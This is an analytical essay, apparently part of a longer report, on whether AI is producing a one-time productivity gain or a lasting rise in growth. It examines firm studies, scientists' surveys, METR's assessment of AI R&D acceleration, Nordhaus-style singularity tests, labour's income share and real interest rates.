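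That pattern looks like a series of steps up, one for each much better model. If the steps kept coming, they would add up to faster growth. But the latest rise rests on about four weeks of data, because the sample ends in late December 2025. The rise is also measured in commits, and judging by the table of production stages, probably only a fraction of it would reach finished software.

The newest work on ordinary firms, Agyekum's *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), proposes a method but reports no results. He proposes to rank Canadian firms by the share of their pre-ChatGPT payroll that went to jobs generative AI could help with, and to compare their productivity before and after ChatGPT's release. He asks whether the gains flatten as firms use AI more heavily, whether later adopters gain less than early ones, and whether the gains level off with time. Only the last question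 separates a level effect from a growth effect, but a yes to any of them would mean that forecasts based on enthusiastic early adopters are too high.

So far Agyekum has run the method only on simulated data for 20,000 invented firms, with diminishing returns built in. The main test would detect those diminishing returns 93 percent of the time, but a simulation provides no evidence about AI's actual effects. Even with real data, there would be no unaffected firms to compare with, because nearly every firm employs some people whose work AI can help with. The method can therefore estimate how much more the highly exposed firms gained than the less exposed ones, but not how much all firms gained. Its period after ChatGPT's release also covers only 2023 to 2025, which is probably too short for a plateau to appear.

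Surveys of firms are more current but cruder, because they rely on managers' impressions. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson cites several 2026 surveys, together with studies of individual workplaces, as evidence that AI had "remarkably little" effect on employment in its first couple of years. Many managers also reported no change in sales per employee, as described earlier. With staff numbers steady, a large gain in output per hour should have raised sales, so these answers suggest that most firms' gains have been small so far. A single survey can't show how those gains change over time, but asking the same firms every year would show whether early adopters' lead keeps growing.

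### Comparing industries

If AI were already raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson tested this for the United States by calculating how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. A sector's contribution is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He then compared these changes with the share of each sector's firms that used AI in 2025, giving larger employers more weight.

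Productivity growth accelerated more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. The main exception is retail, which had low AI use and a large acceleration. When Syverson leaves it out, the correlation more than doubles and is considerably less likely to be a coincidence. He describes this as treading on "thin statistical ice", and he is right to be wary, because dropping the one case that contradicts a theory will almost always make the theory look better. Retail is also a large sector, and its acceleration shows that productivity can rise a lot for reasons other than AI.

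The timing also weakens the test. The later period starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it includes the pandemic, which changed some industries far more than others. Sectors such as information and finance may also have adopted AI early because they were already growing fast and had money to spend. Starting the comparison in 2022 would avoid some of these problems but leave only three years of noisy data.

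Even a strong correlation between AI use and productivity would not distinguish a growth-rate effect from a level effect, because early adopters would pull ahead during the years of adoption under either one. A growth-rate effect would become more likely if productivity in an industry such as finance kept growing faster than it did before adoption, even after AI use there had stopped rising.

### What comparisons between firms leave out

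Comparing adopters with everyone else can overstate or understate the effect of AI. Suppose an online shop uses AI to write better advertisements and takes 5 percent of sales from a rival of the same size. Sales per employee rise by 5 percent at the first shop and fall by 5 percent at the second. An event study would show a gap of 10 percentage points, although the two shops together sell no more than before. Agyekum plans to check for this by looking at whole industries, where such transfers cancel out.

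Gains that spread to other firms have the opposite effect. If a software company uses AI to cut its costs and then lowers its prices, its customers benefit whether or not they use AI. The comparison treats these customers as unaffected, so it understates the total gain. Demirer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking their comparison group from a year earlier, but then anything else that changed during that year counts as an effect of AI.

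The case for a growth effect rests mostly on AI's use in research, which would also produce the largest spillovers. If a laboratory uses AI to invent a better battery, factories everywhere can eventually use the battery, including those that don't use AI. Adopters and non-adopters would then both grow faster, and the gap between them would not widen. Event studies that compare the two groups could therefore find only a one-time gain at every firm that adopted AI, even if AI had permanently raised the economy's growth rate.

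## Evidence on whether AI speeds up research

Output per hour can keep growing faster only if people keep finding useful ideas faster. Economists can look for this directly by measuring whether the same research effort now yields more discoveries. They have good evidence that scientists use AI heavily and think it saves them time. AI has also produced striking results in mathematics and physics, and at one company it seems to be speeding up AI research. No study has yet established a lasting rise in discoveries per unit of effort across a whole field.

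### Ideas per unit of effort

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compiled the best-known record from before current AI. They use this definition:

research productivity = yearly rate of progress / effective research effort

Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which converts the spending into an equivalent number of researchers. Replacing a scientist with computing of the same cost therefore leaves a laboratory's research effort unchanged.

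Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the density of transistors on computer chips, which grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years. Over the same period, the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so the amount of effort that produced 35 percent growth at the start produced about 2 percent at the end. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because chip makers also spend research money on goals other than density, such as lower power use. But Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell in agriculture, measured by crop yields, and in medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it halved every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to hold growth steady.

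If AI doubled US research productivity once, productivity would return to its level of 13 years earlier and then resume its decline. To keep growth steady with a fixed amount of research effort, AI would have to double research productivity every 13 years indefinitely.

Tadepalli's more recent estimate for AI software efficiency is 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has roughly doubled efficiency, compared with about five doublings for chips. AI software has therefore improved about as fast as the effort behind it has grown, which is much less impressive than the raw pace of progress suggests.

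An invented laboratory shows what to look for. It starts with $10 million a year for staff and $2 million for computing, then adopts AI with one of three results:

| | Papers | Useful results | Total spending | Useful results per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 12 | $12 million | 1.0 |
| AI speeds up writing | 150 | 12 | $12 million | 1.0 |
| AI helps, with five times the computing | 150 | 18 | $20 million | 0.9 |
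| AI helps, with 2.5 times the computing | 150 | 18 | $15 million | 1.2 |

In all three cases with AI, the staff could truthfully report saving time and publishing more, but research productivity rises only in the last case. A growth effect would require the last column to keep improving for years and the results to reach products people use.

### What scientists report

The largest body of evidence comes from scientists' own accounts. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

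If a scientist does 45 hours of work in 38, output per hour rises by about 18 percent. A gain of that size across all research would offset a little over three years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Probably not all of the 18 percent will lead to discoveries. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output. Scientists now produce ideas and analysis faster, but they don't run experiments faster. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

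A longer list of hypotheses still helps, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year should choose better ones from a hundred candidates than from thirty. The benefit of adding more candidates would shrink as the list grew. Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions, which could offset some of the benefit.

Scientists mostly use AI for work that they don't consider the most important. In Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists sorted 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. Data analysis and writing each made up about a third of chat sessions, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. But the 528 researchers whom Anthropic surveyed named generating ideas and collecting data as the most important tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's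 data in *Science at the Frontier*. Among 1,819 academics with a special ChatGPT plan, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

The Anthropic economists also modelled how much AI could raise research output. With current capabilities, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI did every non-physical step, it would rise by up to 15 or 16 times. They present these numbers as scenarios because they calculated them from what AI could do and did not count discoveries.

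Expectations are even weaker evidence. In OpenAI's survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI, then judged whether AI would bring it sooner.

Reports of time already saved have problems too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used to judge how much its AI was helping. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and partly because METR's earlier research found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The scientists' estimate of seven hours saved a week may be inaccurate too. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the tools they are studying.

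### Papers, patents and discoveries

Paper counts don't depend on researchers' memories, but they may overstate research progress because writing is one of the tasks AI has made easiest. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 20 percent used AI agents that write and run analysis code. These users posted more working papers than other respondents. However, researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely to use the agents, and they would probably have published more anyway.

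AI may help individual scientists without speeding up progress in their field. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them but narrow the range of topics that science covers. If researchers crowd into the same questions, they duplicate more of one another's work, and each additional researcher adds less.

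Baily and colleagues base part of their case that generative AI is a "microscope", a tool that aids discovery, on patents, what companies tell investors on earnings calls, and the topics of people's queries. Patents come closest to measuring discovery, but a patent count doesn't show how much effort each patent took. Executives also have an incentive to mention AI to investors.

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a study reporting large gains from AI in materials discovery at a company laboratory. MIT later reviewed the work and declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Forecasts that relied on the study lost one of their few direct measurements of AI's effect on discovery.

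Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trial results up to the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. This suggests AI was good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing which biological process to target. The numbers are small, though, and the drugs came from older AI. Trials take years, so drugs designed with the models of 2026 will not provide comparable figures until the 2030s.

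AI's clearest successes are in mathematics and theoretical physics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. To estimate the effect on research productivity, economists would need to know the computing cost and compare it with the human effort a similar result would have taken. Part of the human input is also in dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

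The same month, von Hippel (2026) described in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* how he had challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in particle physics, his former field. He chose the calculation because it seemed to need an enormous amount of computation, and Claude finished it within about a month.

Such problems suit AI partly because their answers can be checked quickly. A computer can verify a formal proof far faster than a chemist can test a catalyst. Choosing questions that matter is harder to automate. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) let Claude look for problems suited to its abilities, and it found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about. Even an important theorem may take decades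 to affect output per hour, if it ever does.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

A rise in research productivity should show up early in AI research, because much of the work is coding and running experiments on computers, and companies track their progress constantly. But published assessments from 2026 disagree on whether it has.

In October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration in Google's AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

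No more than seven weeks later, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu was giving his judgement in an interview, whereas the October finding was based on an index.

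Both statements could be true. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without help, and AI could be a major reason it stayed on trend. Keeping progress on trend would be valuable to Google, but it would not be an acceleration. Faster releases don't prove an acceleration either, since a company can ship smaller improvements more often.

The evidence for a speed-up is better at Anthropic, because outsiders examined it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

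The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

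METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned METR's two numbers into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The result matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

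2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The 1.7 is therefore no independent confirmation of METR's estimate. If the overall speed-up were 1.4, the same calculation would give 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues point out that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing. If doubling staff productivity raises the pace of progress by only about 40 percent, staff would have to be nearly three times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

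Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than twofold. A fuller version that METR read put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

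The speed-up is worth taking seriously because METR had access to internal data, took no payment from Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI progress has been fastest.

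Even if METR is right, a faster pace does not necessarily mean higher research productivity. Besides training, Anthropic needs computing for experiments and for running the AI agents that do research. If spending on all three grew as fast as progress did, the company would be like the laboratory in the third row of the table, with more results but no more per dollar.

The speed-up is also only about a year old. One large improvement in research tools would produce the same year of data as the start of a lasting acceleration, so economists cannot yet tell the two apart, as with national productivity figures. They could do so sooner here, because the data are less noisy and companies know what they spend. Tadepalli notes, however, that each leading developer reports different statistics on its speed-up. If the developers all published yearly gains on a common index, along with their spending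 on staff and on each use of computing, outsiders could calculate research productivity directly.

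## Capital shares, information capital and other signs of a change in growth regime

If machines began to replace workers across the economy, the growth rate would change. A larger share of national income would also go to the owners of capital, and computers and software would make up more of that capital. Economists can already watch for these shifts in income and capital, but some of them began long before ChatGPT, and a large one-time gain from AI would also cause most of them.

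### Why substitution decides whether growth accelerates

The economist William Nordhaus devised the best-known tests of this kind in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He asked when rapid progress in computing would speed up growth across the whole economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between "information capital" (computers and software) and firms' other inputs, chiefly labour.

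In the simplest version of his model, the only inputs are labour, which stays constant, and information capital, which keeps getting better. Then:

growth of output = capital's share of income × (growth in the quality of capital + growth in its quantity)

If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero, and so does growth, because nothing else in the model improves. If it is exactly 1, the share stays constant and growth is steady. If it is above 1, firms use so much more capital as capital improves that its share rises towards 100 percent. Capital then produces more capital with very little labour, and growth accelerates without limit.

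Nordhaus simulated this last case with capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. The table calculates such a path, also assuming that capital starts with 25 percent of income, people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output |
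|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 37% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 44% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 52% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 61% | 12% |
| 60 | 70% | 17% |

Growth rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year in the first decade, so a decade without a noticeable acceleration is weak evidence against an eventual growth explosion.

The United States is not on this path. Capital's share there is about 47 percent, and at that share the simulated economy grows by nearly 8 percent a year, but American business output grew by only 2.6 percent in the year to September 2026. Much of the gap comes from the assumption that all capital improves by 10 percent a year, when most real capital consists of buildings, vehicles and machinery that improve slowly. A rising capital share is a sign of accelerating growth only if information capital is driving the rise.

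The economist John Quiggin makes a related argument about demand for computing in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades, which implies an elasticity close to 1. A modest change in either direction would then determine whether AI takes over the economy or transforms coding and mathematics while leaving many other fields much as they were. In November 2026, Quiggin thought the second outcome slightly more plausible.

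### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived tests from the theory and ran them on American data up to about 2015. An early draft had seven tests, of which two were positive. By 2017 he had one test on consumer demand and six on production, with two weakly positive. The published article, Nordhaus (2021), kept the same six production tests and again concluded that the singularity was not near.

**Consumer demand.** Growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption since 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly toward slower-improving goods, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A shift toward faster-improving goods could have implied a growth-rate effect but not explosive growth, because total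 growth can only approach the rate of the fastest-improving industry. A single large fall in the price of computing would shift spending only once.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour cluster around 1 and cannot reliably distinguish the accelerating case from the other two. Economists often infer this elasticity from capital's share of income, which a temporary burst of automation would also raise, so they could mistake a level effect for high substitutability.

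TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, so Nordhaus's test for accelerating productivity growth was negative. He called the test a weak diagnostic because productivity can accelerate for many reasons, including a level effect.

**Capital's share of income.** This test was positive, as the share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when the share passes 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 at the recent pace, give or take twenty years. Another decade of data barely changes that estimate, since the same pace would take the share from today's 47 percent to 80 percent in the 2090s. But if his mechanism is at work, the rise should speed up. In the simulated path above, the share gains about 5 points in the first decade and 9 in the fifth, and it goes from 47 to 80 percent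 in about 35 years, compared with 70 at a constant pace.

Nordhaus expected capital to grow ever faster than output, but found that the capital-output ratio had drifted down since 1960. The direction in which the ratio should move depends on how statisticians count better chips. If a chip that does twice the work counts as twice the capital, capital outgrows output until workers contribute little to output, and then the two grow at the same rate. If it counts as one chip, output eventually outgrows capital and the ratio falls. A level effect could also move the ratio for some years, down if efficiency improves first and up if the investment comes first.

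Information capital's rising share of all capital was the other positive result, and again Nordhaus put the threshold more than a century away. Software and research drove the rise, while computers and related equipment fell from 4.5 percent of private capital in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012. Any technology that runs on computers would raise information capital's share, so the share would also rise under a level effect, until it reached a new plateau.

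If official statistics missed large improvements in IT, the industries that buy IT should show unexplained growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Nordhaus found no broad sign of this. A level effect would produce unexplained TFP growth while it spread.

The early draft also covered capital goods prices and wages, but he later dropped both. If the growth regime were changing, capital should get cheaper relative to labour at an increasing rate, but the decline slowed from about 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent between 2000 and 2012. Wage growth should also speed up. In his simulation, wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, even as workers' share of income falls towards zero. But real hourly pay in private business grew more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s. A large level effect would also move both series while the gain was spreading.

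### The Stanford tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's idea into a monthly exercise called the Transformation Tracker. It keeps three of his six production tests and adds other series, for a total of twelve. These are the ratings of 1 July 2026, with what a large one-time gain from AI would do to each series:

| Indicator | Rating | Effect of a large one-time gain |
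|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Rises, then returns |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Rises, then returns |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Rises, then returns |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Probably rises for some years |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Rises to a plateau |
| Capital's share in electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Rises to a plateau below 100% |
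| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Rises to a plateau below 100% |
| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Mild | Rises to a plateau |
| Software's share of software and research capital | Mild | Rises to a plateau |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Rises to a plateau |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral | Rises slightly, then returns |
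| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Rises, then returns |

Two readings were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, including all three measures of output and productivity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had counted three mild readings in May. The fourth was the real interest rate, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so have less reason to save.

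No row in the table separates a level effect from a growth effect by its direction, only by whether the rise lasts.

The two capital shares that include suppliers come closest to a direct test. Suppose a factory sells a chip for $100, of which $30 goes to the factory's owners, $20 to its workers and $50 to suppliers. If the suppliers' $50 is ultimately split equally between capital and labour, capital's share is 55 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work anywhere in the supply chain, which is the loop behind explosive growth. The share for electronics, including suppliers, was flat or falling slightly. Official data in FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) point the same way, with capital's direct share in that industry, which leaves out suppliers, falling from 34.0 percent in 2021 to 30.3 percent in 2024.

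Energy use is a less dependable sign. The lab reasons that a rapidly growing stock of machines would need a lot of power even if efficiency improved quickly. But Nordhaus estimated that the energy needed per computation had fallen by a factor of ten trillion since the first electronic computers, so output could in principle grow much faster than energy use. Building data centres also raises electricity use whether or not they raise productivity. If their consumption rose from 4 to 10 percent of today's American total over six years, electricity use would grow about one percentage point a year faster during that time, then slow down again.

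### How much the ratings can show

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how large the deviations from the trend were and how long they lasted. It then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year. The lab calls the evidence strong if the latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild if it is between the 80th and 95th, and contradictory if it is at or below the 20th.

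Because the assumed trend is flat, an indicator can be rated strong just by continuing its past trend. Suppose capital's share rises by half a point a year and typically strays 1.5 points from its trend. The 95th percentile is then about 2.5 points above the 2010 value, and capital's share would reach it by 2015 on its old trend alone. Such an indicator would have been rated strong in every month since 2020, which was before ChatGPT existed. The lab describes both series rated strong in July as continuing a historical upward trend.

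The lab chose this rule because it considers the persistence of a trend to be evidence. That reasoning has some merit for capital's share, which climbs steadily for decades at the start of Nordhaus's simulation. But the rating cannot show whether AI has changed anything. A second rating, measured against the old trend extended to the present, would show that.

The rule works the other way for a series that had been falling, which must climb back to its 2010 value before it counts. Information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to the levels of the early 2000s. Its mild rating is arguably more interesting than either strong one because this series did turn around, although it did so seven years before ChatGPT's release.

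Chance explains some of the other ratings. Even if nothing had changed, each indicator would be rated mild or strong a fifth of the time, so we would expect about two and a half of the twelve to get those ratings, and six did. Without the two strong series, the count is four out of ten. If the indicators were independent, at least that many would be rated mild or strong by luck about one time in eight. But several indicators measure the same shift towards computers, so luck is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests.

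A neutral rating for productivity is weak evidence too. Suppose one-year growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points. An economy that had gained an extra point of growth, as on either path in the worked example, would still rate neutral more than half the time, while one that had gained three points would usually rate strong. The tracker could therefore detect the earlier accelerating scenario within about four years, but it has little power to detect an ordinary growth effect.

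The lab also defines transformation narrowly, as growth that capital can drive on its own because machines replace labour well enough. If AI instead made scientists permanently better at finding useful ideas, output per hour could grow a percentage point faster indefinitely, with no change in labour's share of income or the mix of capital. Nordhaus made the same distinction, noting that his mechanism works through production, not the creation of knowledge. Neutral readings on the share indicators are therefore evidence against widespread automation, but they provide almost no evidence about whether research has sped up.

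### Labour's record-low share

Labor's share of output, which falls as capital's share rises, has attracted the most attention. Workers in American business outside farming received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The share was 53.8 percent a year earlier, which Fortune (2026) reported as a record low at the time. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Commerce Department data also show a decline, with pay and benefits falling to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

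Most of this fall is too old for generative AI to have caused it. At the pace Nordhaus measured, roughly 7 of the 11 points had been lost by 2015. GDN Online lists the usual explanations, including weaker unions and globalisation. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, a partisan account, adds recent tax, immigration and labour policy. Accounting also explains part of the fall, because capital's share includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Computers and software wear out or go out of date quickly, so a shift towards them raises capital's share even if owners are no better off. Nordhaus also warned that some labour income is mistakenly counted as capital income.

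Labour's share fell 1.1 points in the last year, faster than the average of 0.4 points a year since 2000, and AI could be part of the reason. But the series is volatile. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), which covers a slightly broader group of firms, shows labour's share rising at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and falling at 4.9 percent two quarters later.

Pay offers a further check. If all progress came through capital, as in Nordhaus's model, then:

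growth of real hourly pay = growth of output per hour / elasticity of substitution

In the year to September 2026, real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent and output per hour by 2.4 percent. Substitution of capital for labor could explain that whole gap only if the elasticity of substitution were about 3.4. Explaining the longer decline in labor's share of income since 2000 would take an elasticity of about 1.6, if output per hour grew by 2 percent a year. Estimates near 1 imply that other causes, such as weaker bargaining power, explain much of the fall, unless AI has very recently made machines much better substitutes for people. The one-year figure is rough because the official pay series adjusts for consumer prices instead of the prices of what firms sell.

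An AI-driven fall in labour's share as large as some economists consider possible would be much easier to see. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that case, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share, on the paper's measure, drops from 60 to 45 percent. That is a fall of nearly 4 points a year, more than three times the pace of the past year. In the paper's modest case, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, which would be hard to find in any of these series. Even the extreme case could be a level effect, if automation stopped at half of cognitive work and labour's share settled at its lower level.

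## What interest rates and investment reveal about expected growth

Productivity figures and income shares describe what has already happened, but bond prices and investment plans depend on what people expect decades ahead, so in principle they could distinguish a level effect from a growth effect today. As of 2026, long-term interest rates do not indicate that investors confidently expect much faster growth, while AI companies' spending makes sense only if their own industry is about to become far more productive.

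### How expected growth raises interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. A person can spend a dollar today or lend it and spend the proceeds next year. An extra dollar matters less to someone who has more to spend, and economists measure how much less with a curvature parameter. At a curvature of 1, a dollar loses 1 percent of its value to a person for every 1 percent rise in that person's consumption.

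If the person expects to consume 2 percent more next year, next year's dollar is worth 2 percent less than today's. If the person is also impatient and discounts anything a year away by 1 percent, lending is worthwhile only at about 3 percent. In general:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × expected growth of consumption per person

With curvature at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 7 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 8 percent. Economists usually set curvature between 0.5 and 5, so the rate could rise by 2.5 to 25 percentage points.

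A level effect raises interest rates too, but only for the years in which growth is faster. If investors were certain of path A or path B from the worked example, and curvature were 1, real rates would rise by these amounts:

| Rate | Path A (level effect) | Path B (growth effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year bond | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 30-year bond | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Expected for years 5 to 10 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
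| Expected for years 10 to 30 | 0 | 1.0 points |

The last row is the most useful, and anyone can calculate it from the first two, because a 30-year rate is roughly the average of the rates expected in each of the 30 years. It separates a level effect from a growth-rate effect only if the one-time gain has finished spreading by year 10. If that gain took 30 years to arrive, even 30-year bonds could not separate the two effects.

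### Evidence that rates follow expected growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this equation to ask when investors expect transformative AI. With impatience at 1 percent and curvature at 1, expecting growth of 30 percent a year would push the real rate to 31 percent. Fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people who doubt they have a future have less reason to save for it. In the equation, a 1 percent annual risk of extinction has the same effect as an extra percentage point of impatience. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when they first made the argument, in an online post in January 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

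The argument needs evidence that interest rates follow expected growth, but several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues attribute those results to the data. Most of the studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation is changing quickly. Short-term rates are also misleading, because a central bank that raises them slows the economy, so high rates and low growth appear together.

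Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the data are thin, because the US bond series starts in 1999 and the growth figures end in 2022. The 20-year comparison for the United States therefore has only four starting dates, and the four periods overlap almost completely.

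Chow and colleagues' larger test covers 89 countries for which professional forecasters regularly estimate growth and inflation over the next ten years. They subtracted expected inflation and an estimate of default risk from ten-year interest rates, and found that real rates were higher where expected growth was higher and rose when expectations rose. Rates also rose when valuable new patents improved the outlook for growth.

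This is decent evidence that the relationship is positive, but weak evidence about the size of the response to AI. The main regressions leave out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The results mostly held with those cases included, but economic history has few, if any, examples of investors raising their growth forecast from 2 percent to 7 percent.

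### Where long real rates stand

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7 percent in May 2026. That is high by recent standards, since Chow and colleagues put the average for 2022 at 0.7 percent. If people discount the future at 1 percent a year and the curvature of their utility function is 1, a 2.7 percent rate corresponds to consumption growth of 1.7 percent a year, close to the long-run US average.

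The equation is a poor guide to the level of rates, though. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent. On the same assumptions, the equation would imply that buyers expected consumption to shrink by 3.4 percent a year for 50 years. Other forces were clearly holding rates down, and if those forces have weakened, rates would have risen without any change in expected growth. This is a reason to give little weight to the Stanford tracker's "mild" rating for the ten-year real rate.

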